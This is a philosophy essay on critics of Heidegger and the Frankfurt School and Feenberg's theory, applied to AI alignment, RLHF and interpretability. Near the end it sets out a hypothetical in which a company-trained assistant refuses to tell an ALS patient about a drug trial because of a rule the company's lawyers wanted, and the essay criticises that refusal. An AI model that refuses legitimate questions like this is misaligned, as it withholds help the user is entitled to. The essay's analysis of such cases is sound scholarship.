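Verbeek grants that Heidegger may be right about the first step. The third is an interpretation of Heidegger that needs some qualification, as the highway bridge shows. The fifth step is decisive. Verbeek accepts that making a technology requires people to manipulate reality, but denies that this outlook is "the only allowable consequence of using technologies". Someone sending an email doesn't treat the recipient as raw material, and a railway passenger doesn't treat the view that way either.

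His examples for the sixth step are the telephone and the MRI scanner. A telephone presents the person at the other end as a unique individual. The scanner is a harder case for him, and so a more useful one, because he admits that it depends on seeing the body as something to manipulate. He replies that in most cases this way of seeing serves care and respect for the patient. A controlling attitude can therefore be a real part of a technology without defining the whole technology.

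The fifth step seems logically right to me, but it shows only that the makers' controlling outlook need not carry over to users. It might still do so. Perhaps telephones have taught people to expect their friends to be available at any hour. Verbeek concedes that his examples are neither shocking nor surprising, but he thinks this supports his case, because an account that misses something so ordinary must have a blind spot. However, he gives no evidence about how callers or radiologists see other people, and Heidegger would not have accepted their own impressions as final. Heidegger described a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather without realising that his work serves the newspapers.

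Steps 1 to 4 support the conclusion that Heidegger's verdict would be the same for every modern technology, and steps 5 to 7 that it would be wrong for some. A reader could therefore accept the first group of steps and reject the second.

### Achterhuis and the happiness of television viewers

Achterhuis kept more of the classical thinkers' views than his talk of breaking with them suggests. He thinks their great discovery was that the modern technological approach to reality was entirely new. In earlier cultures, shared symbols and customs guided what craftsmen made, whereas Bacon wanted his ideal scientists to work towards "the effecting of all things possible". Achterhuis even agrees with the classical thinkers that we live in a realised utopia. The list of hoped-for achievements at the end of Bacon's *New Atlantis* begins with longer life, slower ageing and less pain, and medicine has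 made some progress towards all three.

Achterhuis gave up the classical thinkers' assumption that a realised utopia must turn out to be a nightmare. They had not found out how people were living in it. He also thinks they lost their nerve. Heidegger saw that technology was radically different from language, but went back to language for protection from it, and others wanted inherited values to keep technology within limits. Achterhuis thinks technology changes those values as it develops, so philosophers can't simply rely on them to limit it.

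He is hardest on Albert Borgmann, because Borgmann had seemed to care about evidence. Borgmann's central idea is the device paradigm, a pattern in which a device supplies a commodity without effort from the user and hides the machinery that produces it. Central heating supplies warmth this way, whereas a hearth needs somebody to chop wood and tend the fire. Borgmann thinks devices leave us disengaged, and recommends "focal" practices, such as running and the shared meal, as a remedy.

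Borgmann claimed that people in technologically advanced countries are no happier than people elsewhere, and he agreed to judge this by people's own reports of their happiness. The philosopher Gordon Brittan responded with survey research by Ruud Veenhoven, a Dutch specialist on happiness, and Borgmann seemed to concede the point. Achterhuis thinks this should have refuted the whole theory, which depends on the idea that technology doesn't deliver the happiness it promises. But Borgmann kept the theory. He granted that 85 million people watching the Super Bowl were enjoying something together, yet still compared the attraction of television to an addiction. Achterhuis concludes, "I cannot think of one empirical finding that might falsify Borgmann's theory".

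A philosopher may say that people can enjoy something that is bad for them, but Achterhuis's criticism is fair because Borgmann chose the test himself. It is a different criticism from Ihde's, though. Borgmann doesn't judge all artifacts alike, since he prefers the hearth to central heating. Achterhuis, a devoted runner, doubts that Borgmann has drawn the line in the right place, and points out that running relies on a good deal of modern equipment and infrastructure. So a theory can distinguish between artifacts and still be closed to evidence. For example, a philosopher might condemn RLHF, praise interpretability, and refuse to say what finding would change his mind about either.

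### What the charge requires

Kroes and Meijers, who led the branch of the empirical turn that studies engineers, complained that philosophers had treated technology as a black box. The older philosophers discussed its meaning and effects but ignored how engineers design, produce and maintain things. Kroes and Meijers wanted to know, for instance, how an artifact's physical structure relates to its function, a question that arises whenever something breaks. By this standard even some leaders of the other branch had failed, and Kroes and Pitt seem to have counted Ihde among the philosophers who needed correcting.

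The critics therefore agree that the classical thinkers were too general and too gloomy, but they disagree about why. Ihde and Verbeek blame abstraction. Feenberg does not object to abstract theory, but blames the idea that technology has an essence nobody could reform. Kroes and Meijers blame an evaluative stance, because philosophers who asked only moral questions about technology were likely to find a threat.

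None of these faults is enough to produce the same verdict on every artifact. Thermodynamics is extremely abstract, but it sets different limits on the efficiency of different engines. Restaurant critics evaluate things for a living, and they give different restaurants different reviews. Pessimism isn't even necessary, since an enthusiast who welcomed every invention would also give them all the same verdict. Treating artifacts as black boxes doesn't prevent comparison either, since doctors could compare drugs by their results before anyone knew how the drugs worked.

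The charge depends on steps 2 and 3 of Verbeek's argument, that the critic judges technologies by a condition they all share and by nothing else. It doesn't depend on the examples of the telephone and the violin, so it is easier to establish than the charge that Heidegger was wrong, but it is also less damaging.

It also doesn't require an agreed meaning for the word "empirical", which philosophers of the empirical turn never settled on. For Ihde and Verbeek, empirical philosophy means developing theory from cases, not applying a ready-made theory to them. Yet in *Transcendence in Technology* (2015), an article about religion, Verbeek and Ciano Aydin applied their own theory and left particular technologies for future research. Feenberg moves back and forth between theory and case. Kroes and Meijers ask for adequate descriptions of engineering practice. None of them sets out the procedure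 a social scientist would expect, such as whom to interview and how to analyse the answers.

In his book, Verbeek relied on detailed research when he wrote about the oven's controls, but on his own reflections when he wrote about the telephone. Reading Heidegger is enough to establish that he would judge the two alike. But to establish that he would be wrong about the telephone, we need to know something about the people who use it, and a philosopher's impression of them is not much better than Heidegger's.

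### Better methods that change nothing

Shakeri is a good test case for the objection because he openly argues that better machine learning methods would not change his verdict. Ihde and Verbeek made their arguments years before he wrote, so the application to him is mine.

Shakeri finds that calculation is the condition behind machine learning, and all the improved methods he considers meet it. He says that these advances add to the "ontic complexity" of machine learning without changing its essence. This is almost exactly step 4, which Verbeek derives as a problem for Heidegger, though Shakeri presents it as a discovery.

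His treatment of temperature shows what this means in practice. A language model also uses softmax when it chooses its next word, to turn the candidates' scores into probabilities. Developers can first divide the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the attention example, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, and the top word has a probability of about 0.67. At a temperature of 10, the three probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the model chooses almost at random. At 0.1, the top word has a probability of more than 0.9999.

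Shakeri compares very high temperatures to levelling, because all differences disappear. He compares very low ones to what Heidegger called idle talk (*Gerede*), because the model outputs the most likely word as if with complete conviction. He finds a different fault in each setting, but he doesn't suggest that one in between would be any better. He objects to engineers having a dial for such things, and he gives them no help in deciding where to set it.

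Shakeri has a defence that Heidegger lacked. He says he doesn't claim that fairness methods are wrong, only that they remain within calculation. If he stopped there, he would be describing a condition without judging anything by it, and Verbeek could not object. But the description would also be rather uninformative, since nobody denied that a better calculation is still a calculation.

Shakeri also holds that people who encode values as targets for a program change the values themselves, turning them into resources to maximise. Suppose a hospital's program misses 12 of every 100 sick patients in one group and 4 of every 100 in another, and the hospital retrains it with a rule that the gap must not exceed 2 in 100. On Shakeri's account, justice has now become a quantity to trade against accuracy. Verbeek could answer as he did about the MRI scanner. The staff may have wanted the rule because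 they think every patient deserves the same attention, and they can go on thinking so after writing it down as a number. They might also decide that once the gap is below 2 they need not think about justice any more, and then Shakeri would be right about them. We would have to study the hospital to find out which happened.

Shakeri's appeal to the programs' lack of care has a similar weakness. He describes a policing program that maximises arrests and so keeps sending officers to neighbourhoods they already police heavily. He also describes a recommendation program that maximises engagement and learns to promote outrage. As with the triage program, Shakeri accepts the engineers' explanation that somebody chose the wrong objective, but considers it incomplete.

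The engineers' explanation helps to show why one program fails and another doesn't, since the recommendation program would have promoted different things with a different objective. A lack of care can't explain that difference, because a program that recommends gardening videos to contented gardeners lacks care too. Shakeri partly concedes this when he says that he is only diagnosing the kind of thing that fails in this way, not offering a rival account of the causes.

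Multistability makes it difficult to maintain Shakeri's distinction between interpretability, which he leaves within enframing, and the right to contest a decision, which he welcomes. A company might use an interpretability tool to learn which features of a post keep people scrolling. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan might use the same tool to show that the bank's program relied on her postcode, and so persuade somebody to reconsider. Without the tool, she may be unable to contest the decision.

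## The Frankfurt School's case and Feenberg's revision of it

The woman whose bank refused her a loan can use an interpretability tool only if somebody gives her access to it. The bank may prefer not to, and making the tool more accurate does not change that. The Frankfurt School centred its criticism of technology on such matters, asking whose purposes a technique serves and who ends up under whose control. Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse died decades before anyone trained a modern language model, so applying their work to alignment means extrapolating from it.

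### Horkheimer on means and ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer wrote that people who have to explain what reason is tend to hesitate and then say that reasonable things are useful ones. He called this kind of reason subjective. People who reason this way look for suitable means to purposes they more or less take for granted. If they examine a purpose at all, they ask only whether it serves the interests of some person or community.

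Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists believed in what Horkheimer calls objective reason. They thought that the world has a rational order that includes human aims, and that a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits that order. They considered working out the means to an end only a small part of reason.

Suppose a town has to choose between a library and a casino. Its councillors can use subjective reason to work out which would cost less or attract more visitors, but not whether learning is a better aim than gambling. If they judge learning and gambling by how well each serves some further aim, they are only comparing them as means.

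Horkheimer thinks philosophers brought this about by their own success. They used reason to discredit superstition, then criticized their own ideas of justice and the good in the same way, until these looked like superstitions too. People went on valuing justice, but calling it better than injustice had come to sound as meaningless as calling red more beautiful than blue. He considers this politically dangerous because, if powerful business groups find that a dictatorship would suit them, the only way to show that they are unreasonable is to show that it would harm their own interests.

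This is the instrumental reason that his followers find in modern technology. In *End of Reason*, Horkheimer summed it up as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends" and wrote that it had become as indispensable in war as it had always been in business.

Alignment, as developers usually define it, is a problem for subjective reason, which Horkheimer says comes down to an ability to calculate probabilities and so to fit means to a given end. That is a fair description of what a language model does when it books a flight. Developers can succeed at alignment without anyone asking whether the intended aims are good. For example, a system that did exactly what a secret police force intended would be perfectly aligned with it.

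An engineer can reply that people disagree about ultimate ends, so it is more modest to build systems that serve the aims people actually have. Horkheimer's example of the dictatorship shows the danger of that modesty, but it doesn't supply a standard that everyone could accept. His contrast is more useful for comparing ways of writing a model's principles. He observed that ideals such as justice keep some prestige because venerable documents endorse them, even if nobody can defend them by argument. A company that copied its principles from a declaration of rights would be relying on that prestige. If it published its reasons for each principle, and dropped a principle when critics refuted those reasons, it would be doing some of the reasoning about ends that Horkheimer thought people had abandoned. He could therefore judge two companies differently even if they used the same training method.

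### From mastering nature to mastering people

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people who try to master nature end up mastering one another too. Enlightened thinkers had hoped to free people from fear by giving them power over nature, but Horkheimer and Adorno argue that what people want to learn from nature is how to dominate both it and other human beings. They compare enlightened thinking to a dictator, who knows his subjects only so far as he can manipulate them.

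It isn't obvious why mastery of nature should go together with mastery of people, since a smallholder who digs her own field masters a bit of nature without commanding anybody. Horkheimer and Adorno explain the link partly through abstraction, which treats particular things as interchangeable. In an ancient sacrifice, a lamb might stand in for a firstborn child, but once the priest had chosen that lamb no other would do, whereas a laboratory rabbit is just one specimen of its kind. Markets similarly turn unlike things into comparable quantities, and people then have to shape themselves to fit whatever they can sell.

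Horkheimer and Adorno also argue that power over people came before detached thinking. Their example is Homer's Odysseus, who can look out over his estate in the evening and sleep in peace because his servants are outside guarding it. On their account, thinkers could stand back from objects only because landowners had other people to do the work. Their evidence is mostly literary, as Achterhuis complained of Mumford's, and the smallholder remains a counterexample. But the account is plausible for large enterprises, whose owners master very little without other people's labour.

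An AI company is a large enterprise in this sense. To stop a model from producing violent or obscene answers, somebody may have to read and mark such answers, and the company can pay raters to do that while its engineers look at scores. The parallel with Odysseus's servants is weaker for methods such as constitutional AI, where a model judges the answers instead.

Developers who control a machine can also control its users. Limiting what an assistant will discuss also limits what people can learn from it. This is welcome when somebody asks how to make a poison, but alarming when a government has ordered the assistant not to mention a massacre.

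Horkheimer and Adorno's stated aim was to prepare a positive idea of enlightenment, free from "blind domination", and they did not conclude that people should give up reason. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) argues that they achieved this aim. If that reading is right, they would not object to an off switch as such, but would ask who had access to it.

### Marcuse's other technology

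In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) explains why people who live under such control seldom object to it. A serf depended on a particular lord and knew it. In modern society, he argues, people depend on the market and a vast technical apparatus, which seem to be simply the way things are. The apparatus also makes them richer, so submitting to it looks sensible. Marcuse calls the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom".

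Marcuse thinks technology's neutrality is what makes it so useful to people in power. The same computer can serve a capitalist administration or a socialist one. Since Galileo, scientists have described nature in quantities and left purposes out. In the resulting picture, matter can serve any purpose, and whoever runs the society supplies the purposes. Marcuse calls this way of thinking technological rationality. He doesn't accuse physicists of serving the powerful deliberately, and he accepts that modern science is far more objectively valid than what came before it.

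The mathematics of RLHF is neutral in the same way. It works as well with raters who reward flattery as with raters who reward honesty, and a company's commercial needs may determine which of these the raters reward. On Marcuse's view, this neutrality explains why RLHF suits its owners.

Marcuse also quotes a French passage that fits AI better than his own remarks about computers. According to the passage, the machine is a slave that helps to make other slaves, people can't easily free themselves by passing slavery on to other beings, whether human, animal or mechanical, and ruling over a nation of machines is still ruling. This would be an objection to alignment even if the machines felt nothing, because it concerns the habits of those who command. But Marcuse offers no evidence that commanding machines makes people readier to command each other, and using household machines such as dishwashers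 does not seem to have that effect.

Heidegger said little about what a better modern technology would be like, but Marcuse describes one in some detail. People would keep the existing technical base and rebuild it for other ends. Marcuse insists that the new ends must shape "the construction of the machinery" as well as its use. Planners could calculate, for example, the least labour that would meet everyone's vital needs, or how much care a society could give the sick and the old if no other interests interfered.

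Van der Haak rightly presents Marcuse as a critic of the tendency to define values in quantities, but Marcuse also expected scientists to go on to "the quantification of values". Shakeri objects to encoding values at all, but Marcuse would be more likely to ask which values a company had encoded and what political obstacles had kept it from encoding better ones.

Marcuse thought there were two ways to master nature, "a repressive and a liberating one", the second of which reduces misery, violence and cruelty. He warned against expecting the liberating kind from technical progress alone, or from handing the machinery over to the state and its planners. By this standard, a government that took over the AI companies would not necessarily improve alignment.

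### The telephone and the radio

The complaint about Technology with a capital T fits this tradition less well than it fits Heidegger. In *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) blame the sameness of films and broadcasts on technology's "function in today's economy", not on technology as such. They also contrast the telephone, which lets its users speak, with radio, which turns everyone into a listener. Nobody has given those listeners a way to answer. So their judgment depends on a feature of the device that engineers could alter.

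Adorno and Horkheimer are much less discriminating about products. They say any child can see that the difference between Chrysler's cars and General Motors' is basically illusory, and that the differences between a studio's expensive and cheap films are shrinking. When the public shows any spontaneity, talent scouts and studio competitions absorb it. They call even the public's liking for what it gets "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Achterhuis's criticism of Borgmann applies here too, because if people's satisfaction counts as a symptom, it is unclear what could refute the diagnosis. But Adorno and Horkheimer had noticed a real problem. If a company trains a chatbot on the ratings of users who learned what to expect from its earlier chatbots, high ratings are not independent evidence that the new one serves those users well.

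A chatbot looks more like a telephone than a radio because users can reply, but their replies go to the machine and may never reach the people who decided how it should behave. A button for rating answers changes little if the company alone decides what to do with the ratings. A procedure that obliged the company to respond would change more, and anyone who applied the telephone test consistently would have to judge it more favorably.

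Verbeek's argument against Heidegger includes the premise that one condition underlies every modern technology. Marcuse is harder to place because he would mostly agree about the technology existing societies have produced, but he thinks the condition arose in history and that people could end it. He therefore judges existing technologies much alike and contrasts them with technologies nobody has built. In *One-Dimensional Man* he admits that he wavers between two contradictory hypotheses, one of which is that advanced industrial society can hold back any fundamental change for the foreseeable future. If that hypothesis is true, every reform of alignment will look like another way of preserving the existing society.

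*Dialectic of Enlightenment* has a similar problem. Horkheimer and Adorno trace domination back to Odysseus, so the historical condition they describe spans nearly three thousand years. A condition that old can't explain much about how RLHF differs from monitoring.

### Feenberg's two levels

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg tries to keep the older critics' general insight while making room for the differences they missed. He agrees with Heidegger that techniques are not neutral and that modern people have lost sight of what they sacrifice to technology. He also thinks that sociologists' many case studies have divided technology into pieces too small to raise philosophical questions. He says that even if the Japanese and the Americans disagree about sushi and hamburgers for generations, cultural difference no longer matters if that is all that separates them.

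Feenberg charges both Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, with essentialism. In his view, they try to derive a theory of history from a few features that all technical action shares. He finds Heidegger unclear about whether enframing is an attitude or something in the design of modern devices. If it is an attitude, people could have a free relation to technology without changing a single power station. Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental action has refuted that idea. If it is in the design, Heidegger should be able to say which designs would be better, but he can't.

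Habermas separates action that aims at success from communication that aims at understanding, and he objects when people pursue success in settings such as the family, where they should be trying to understand each other. He treats technology as neutral when it stays in its proper place. A follower of his could object to a chatbot that brings up children, but would have little to say about how a company had trained it.

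Feenberg keeps these accounts as a description of one level of technology, which he calls primary instrumentalization and finds in every society. Someone making a wheel takes a tree trunk out of the forest (decontextualization) and attends only to its roundness, ignoring the shade and habitat it provided (reductionism). The maker or user is largely unaffected by his own action, as when a hunter kills a rabbit and feels only a slight pressure on his shoulder (autonomization). People also use tendencies they can't change to their own advantage, as a clockmaker uses gravity and a company uses its customers' habits (positioning).

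This process alone does not produce a working device. To become a wheelbarrow, the wheel still needs a handle, a container and paint against rust. Feenberg calls this step systematization. It is part of what he calls secondary instrumentalization, in which people fit technical objects into nature and society and restore some of what they had stripped away. Through mediation, they give things ethical and aesthetic qualities, as when an arrow-maker chooses a feather for ritual reasons as well as for flight. Through vocation, the work does change the worker, as when someone who hunts for a living acquires a hunter's outlook. Through initiative, the people whom managers hope to steer can cooperate among themselves or use a system in ways that nobody planned.

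According to Feenberg, capitalists had good reason to neglect vocation and initiative. The owner of an enterprise no longer had the responsibilities for people and places that traditionally came with technical power, and could profit by breaking skilled work into simple tasks under central management. Feenberg thinks Heidegger saw the results and mistook them for the essence of technology.

If capitalism is to blame, we would expect non-capitalist societies to have built different machines. Feenberg raises this problem himself and admits that neither Russian nor Chinese communism produced fundamentally distinctive devices. He answers that smaller differences exist, often in important areas such as medical care and work, and that they may grow. This is a reasonable hope, but the communist record is still evidence against the larger claim that a different economy would bring different technology.

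His two levels help to separate things that Heidegger's account treats as one. In RLHF, developers take a judgment out of the conversation where somebody might have needed it, reduce it to a choice between two answers, and need never meet the person who chose. All of this is primary instrumentalization, and it happens wherever anyone uses the method. But companies may organize the work differently. One may pay strangers by the click, leaving them with very little vocation or initiative. Another may employ nurses, who have a vocation, to judge medical answers, and give them some initiative by letting them argue over hard cases and rewrite the instructions.

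Feenberg also uses the term "technical code" for a design standard that has social interests built into it but that people have come to regard as purely technical. He compares this mistake to thinking of a price as a property of the goods, when it comes from a relation between those who make them and those who buy them. The instructions that define a good answer for raters are a likely place to find a technical code. If a company tells raters to mark down any answer that might get it sued, the model will learn to be cautious, and an engineer who joins the company later may see that caution as simply good behaviour.

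Feenberg denies that ethical demands always make technology less efficient. He borrows the idea of concretization from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for designs in which one part does several jobs. The metal skin of a car, for example, keeps out the weather and reduces drag. Feenberg thinks designers can sometimes build a social demand into a device in the same way, so that meeting the demand also makes the device work better. He would therefore expect some fairness rules to avoid the trade-off Shakeri described.

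### What users did to Teletel

Feenberg's best-known evidence comes from Teletel, the French computer network that people reached from home terminals called Minitels. Its planners meant it to distribute information, but users soon began to send each other messages instead, and it became "the world's first and largest electronic singles bar". The creators of such networks considered much of this traffic trivial or offensive, but designers later altered the technology to suit it. By the time Feenberg was writing, anyone listing the main functions of a computer would have included communication, which most experts had thought marginal only ten years before.

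With the microwave oven, the manufacturers acted first, whereas here the users did. Their new use also became part of the design, which Ihde's multistability doesn't require.

Feenberg offers a more serious example of liberation than a singles bar. In 1995 he studied an online group for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. About 500 patients and carers read the discussions, and several dozen took an active part. They wrote about dependency, dying and sexual desire, perhaps more frankly because they knew each other only online. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the American ALS society.

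Borgmann claimed that people who live through computer networks are "insubstantial and disoriented" once they are cut off from them. The ALS group shows this is too sweeping. However, we can't infer from one group what most people did online, and listing priorities doesn't by itself change anyone's treatment.

### Who writes a model's principles

Applied to an AI system, Feenberg's theory raises the questions of who sets its rules and who can contest them. Suppose a company trains an assistant on a written rule to answer any question about experimental treatments by telling the user to see a doctor. The company's lawyers proposed this to avoid lawsuits. A man with ALS who has already seen four doctors asks about a drug trial, and the assistant politely refuses to answer.

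In one version of the story, the patient can mark the assistant's refusal as unhelpful. The company counts these complaints, decides that lawsuits would cost more than a few unhappy patients, and keeps the rule. The refusal is what Feenberg calls a technical code, because it makes the lawyers' concern look like ordinary good manners.

In another version, patients' groups can challenge a principle before a panel of patients, doctors and company staff. The company has to give its reasons in public and, if it loses, retrain the model. The patients win, and the new principle requires the assistant to describe the trial, make clear what is still unproven, and list the known dangers.

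Both versions use the same training method, so a critic who objected only to encoding values would judge them alike. Feenberg could prefer the second because the patient gets a better answer and because people affected had a say. The latter reason would hold even if the panel had upheld the old rule and the assistant behaved identically in both versions.

On Feenberg's view, this judgment about the company is also a judgment about alignment, because a technology includes more than the device. He points out that managers, a union and the local town may each treat the same firm as part of a different system, and that engineers tend to adopt the managers' view without noticing. He would therefore count the people who rate the assistant's answers, use it or suffer from its mistakes as part of the technology.

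He could ask similar questions about other methods. If a company monitors its assistant's conversations, he could ask whether users can see what it has recorded and appeal against a block. He could also ask whether the woman who wants to know why she didn't get her loan has a right to use the interpretability tool.

But Feenberg's enthusiasm for unplanned uses causes a problem here. Someone who tricks the assistant into explaining how to make a poison is also using it in a way its designers tried to prevent, and developers work on alignment partly to stop such people. Feenberg can answer that his standards come from the resistance of people whose lives a technology damages. The poisoner's victims would be among them, and they would want the limit kept. So the theory can support the patient against the lawyers and the victims against the poisoner, but only by considering who gets hurt, because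 the fact that users have taken over a system doesn't by itself justify what they do with it.

### Democratic control is still control

A Heideggerian could accept all this and still say that the panel has joined in the ordering. Patients and doctors now help adjust the assistant until it delivers what they want, so more people treat it as something to keep available for use. Feenberg's answer to who should have control does not address Heidegger's worry about the wish to control everything.

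Feenberg's work contains a reply. If the danger lies in separating things from their surroundings and using them for our own ends, it began with the knife and the wheel, and Heidegger has no objection specific to modern technology. Releasement would not get the patient a different answer either. Somebody would have to change the design, so it matters who decides. Feenberg says that online meetings where dying people discuss their illness are "certainly not" just another instance of "technological thinking".

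That answer is more an assertion than an argument, and Thomson could object to the rest of the reply that attitudes matter for their own sake, whatever happens to the design. Feenberg's criteria also give a panel no obvious reason to leave something alone. Marcuse had gone further. He thought that a peaceful society might need less power over things as well as a fairer distribution of that power, and a panel that took him seriously could vote not to build the assistant at all.

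Adorno and Horkheimer would worry instead that the assistants panel members already used had shaped what they wanted. The panel might then vote for principles that made the next assistant even more agreeable. Feenberg could reply that people on a panel have to give each other reasons, unlike raters who work alone. He could also point to Teletel, whose users wanted something the planners had never thought to offer.

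## The defence of thinking about technology as a whole

Feenberg's dispute with Heidegger's defenders peaked in 2000, when he and Thomson argued in print over whether Heidegger was an essentialist. Thomson answered that an essence, in Heidegger's sense, is the way an age understands what things are, and does not exist outside society and history. Thomson later distinguished five stages in the history of that understanding.

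Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, report that the dispute then centred on the rare passages in which Heidegger spoke well of a modern technology, as he did of the highway bridge. Feenberg said that a single instance doesn't prove a rule, while Thomson thought one was enough. Thomson was right if the charge was that Heidegger condemned every modern technology, since one exception refutes a claim about all of them. But the exception doesn't explain what a technology has to be like for Heidegger to judge it favourably. Feenberg eventually admitted that his real objection was to Heidegger's critique of modernity, which left the charge of essentialism largely unresolved. Other philosophers have since found different grounds for thinking about technology as a whole, some of which don't depend on Heidegger.

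### What a list of artifacts can refute

Ihde had offered musical instruments as a counterexample to enframing. Ginev thinks Ihde can use such examples to refute Heidegger only by assuming that Heidegger was asking the sort of question that philosophers of technology and of the environment ask today. Heidegger was instead asking about the history of being, or how each age understands what it is for anything to exist.

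*The Question Concerning Technology* supports Ginev here. In it, Heidegger says that enframing is never the essence of technology "in the sense of a genus". "All trees lose their leaves in winter" is a claim about a genus, and one pine refutes it. Heidegger's claim is about how things show up to people, so one unusual artifact can't refute it in the same way.

However, other evidence might count against the Heideggerian view. Suppose a visitor reports that the people of a certain town have come to see everything in terms of its price. A wedding ring without a price tag would not prove him wrong, but if the townspeople were offended when he asked what the ring would sell for, he ought to reconsider. Verbeek's claim that callers meet each other as individuals is evidence of this sort, and so is Ihde's violin if we consider how the player treats the wood and strings. A Heideggerian could insist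 that the townspeople's offence also belongs to the age of pricing, but would then have to say how they would behave if they did not see everything in terms of its price.

Robert Scharff, who argued with Ihde about this for years, shows what such a claim might look like for computing. In a passage that Li and Hu quote, he says we can love information technologies and study them as concretely as we like, as long as we also consider the "ontological atmosphere" in which we use them. In that atmosphere, people come to define thought as neural networking, and intelligence as having a big memory and processing symbols quickly. A list of devices can't settle this claim, but somebody could investigate it by, for instance, comparing how schoolteachers described clever children before and after computers became common.

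Li and Hu explain why the appeal to ontology persuaded so few of Heidegger's critics. The critics already knew the distinction between the ontic and the ontological, but they objected that if the essence of technology is nothing technological, neither people nor artifacts seem able to affect it. Feenberg held that "the ontic strikes back at the ontological", so that changes in particular things can alter how people understand things in general. Hubert Dreyfus, defending Heidegger, held that the understanding comes first and that things show up in its light. The two sides therefore disagreed about the distinction that was supposed to settle their dispute, and Heidegger later considered dropping that distinction.

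Ginev thinks Ihde has a better objection than the violin example. Heidegger believed that the spirit of enframing was already at work in modern physics. Ihde points out that scientists, like carpenters, also stop noticing their instruments while they use them. Ginev concludes that science serves enframing only if an ideal of pure objectivity governs it exclusively, and he sees no reason why that ideal must. A Heideggerian can't dismiss this objection as a category mistake, because it concerns how things show up to scientists, not which machines they own.

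### The attitude of the researcher

Ihde and Verbeek's approach, postphenomenology, draws on phenomenology, the study of lived experience, to find out how particular technologies shape what people perceive and do. They call this shaping technological mediation, because an artifact helps form both its user and the world the user experiences. In *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016) ask the same sort of question about the researchers themselves.

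They begin with Ihde's example of chopping wood. A skilled woodcutter attends to the log. She doesn't notice the axe or think of herself as a subject facing an object. She can step back and think that way, but only later and with effort. Ihde and Verbeek conclude that philosophers shouldn't start from the division between subjects and objects.

Heidegger had examined this stepping back in his early lectures at Freiburg, before *Being and Time*. He called the sciences' detached stance the theoretical attitude (*theoretische Einstellung*). Geneticists, for example, study the structure and functions of a genome but don't ask how it comes to be there for them as an object. Heidegger punned that once a researcher adopts an *Einstellung*, her living relation to the thing is *eingestellt*, or stopped. He didn't blame scientists for this, but he thought that philosophers of experience had to examine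 the relation as well as the thing, and so could not simply adopt the attitude themselves.

According to Zwier, Blok and Lemmens, Ihde and Verbeek take a detached view when they claim that multistability describes technologies more adequately than enframing does. To compare a description with what it describes, Ihde and Verbeek have to stand back and treat a woodcutter and her axe, for example, as an object. By their own account, this is a special way of relating to things, which needs explaining.

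Ihde and Verbeek also have trouble saying why their description is the better one. Saying that technologies really are multistable would give technology an essence after all, and saying that human thought has to work this way would be a transcendental argument. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens think that in practice they appeal to usefulness. Ihde complained that Heidegger's analysis gave no way to distinguish playing an instrument from genetic manipulation, and that it "has no utility". Verbeek recommends the study of mediation to designers and to anyone who wants to anticipate the political effects of a technology. But judging things by their usefulness is a chief characteristic of what Heidegger called enframing. So Ihde and Verbeek, while rejecting his account, have unwittingly given an example of what he described. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens add that this is no insult, because enframing is not a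 human failing.

Zwier, Blok and Lemmens have a fair case against Ihde, who used the word "utility" himself. Their case against Verbeek is weaker. In a passage they quote, he says he wants concepts that "make visible and understand as many aspects of reality as possible". People can want to see more of reality without wanting to use it, and Heidegger also wanted his readers to see something. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens admit in a note that utility is only part of what Heidegger meant by challenging-forth, which also involves calculation, assured supply and the will to power. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine, which Heidegger contrasts with the hydroelectric plant, was built to be useful too, so a theory doesn't belong to enframing just because it helps designers.

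Verbeek had partly anticipated the argument in *What Things Do*, where he said that although we reach things only in mediated ways, we can still say something about the roles they play. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens agree, but think this makes it hard for him to call his account more adequate than Heidegger's. That doesn't seem to follow, because Verbeek's complaint was that Heidegger had left something out. Two people may each see a house only through their own window, but if one reports a door and a chimney and the other only a chimney, the first has left out less.

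So the argument raises a question Verbeek had not asked, but it gives him no reason to withdraw what he said about telephones. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens come close to conceding this. They accept the criticism of Heidegger as far as it concerns relations between people and artifacts, and they suggest that Verbeek could treat their question as one more aspect of reality to make visible. They also ask Heidegger whether artifacts can change how things show up in the first place. For example, the camera obscura, a dark box that projects an image of the scene outside, may have influenced Descartes's idea of the world as mere extended matter.

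### What all the devices do together

Borgmann's argument for a general view of technology requires no position on being. Verbeek had objected that a CD player lets its owner listen closely to Bach's cello suites without having to find a cellist, so a device need not leave people disengaged. Borgmann granted that people can use a CD player this way, but asked whether they do. He was concerned with the total effect of all the devices people have, which he thought was depressing, at least in the United States. He suggested that we might need something like Heidegger's comprehensive account to describe it.

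As Borgmann says, this is an empirical question, so he is holding the empirical philosophers to their own standard. Anyone who studies devices one at a time could miss the answer. If a woman spends nine minutes a day on each of twenty phone apps, no single app takes up much of her time, but together they take three hours. Verbeek concedes that analysing the possible relations between people and products doesn't show which relations will actually arise.

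But Borgmann gave no figures, and he had earlier kept his theory of devices when a survey of happiness went against it. A depressing total wouldn't show that all devices share an essence. Suppose one of the twenty apps takes two hours a day and the other nineteen take three minutes each. The total is still just under three hours, but the woman's complaint is against one app. She could find this out only by looking at the apps separately.

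The same question applies to chatbots. A student may lose nothing by getting an essay outline from a chatbot, but if everyone in her year uses the same chatbot for outlines, their essays may become alike, and nobody would discover that by watching one student.

### Technology at the scale of the planet

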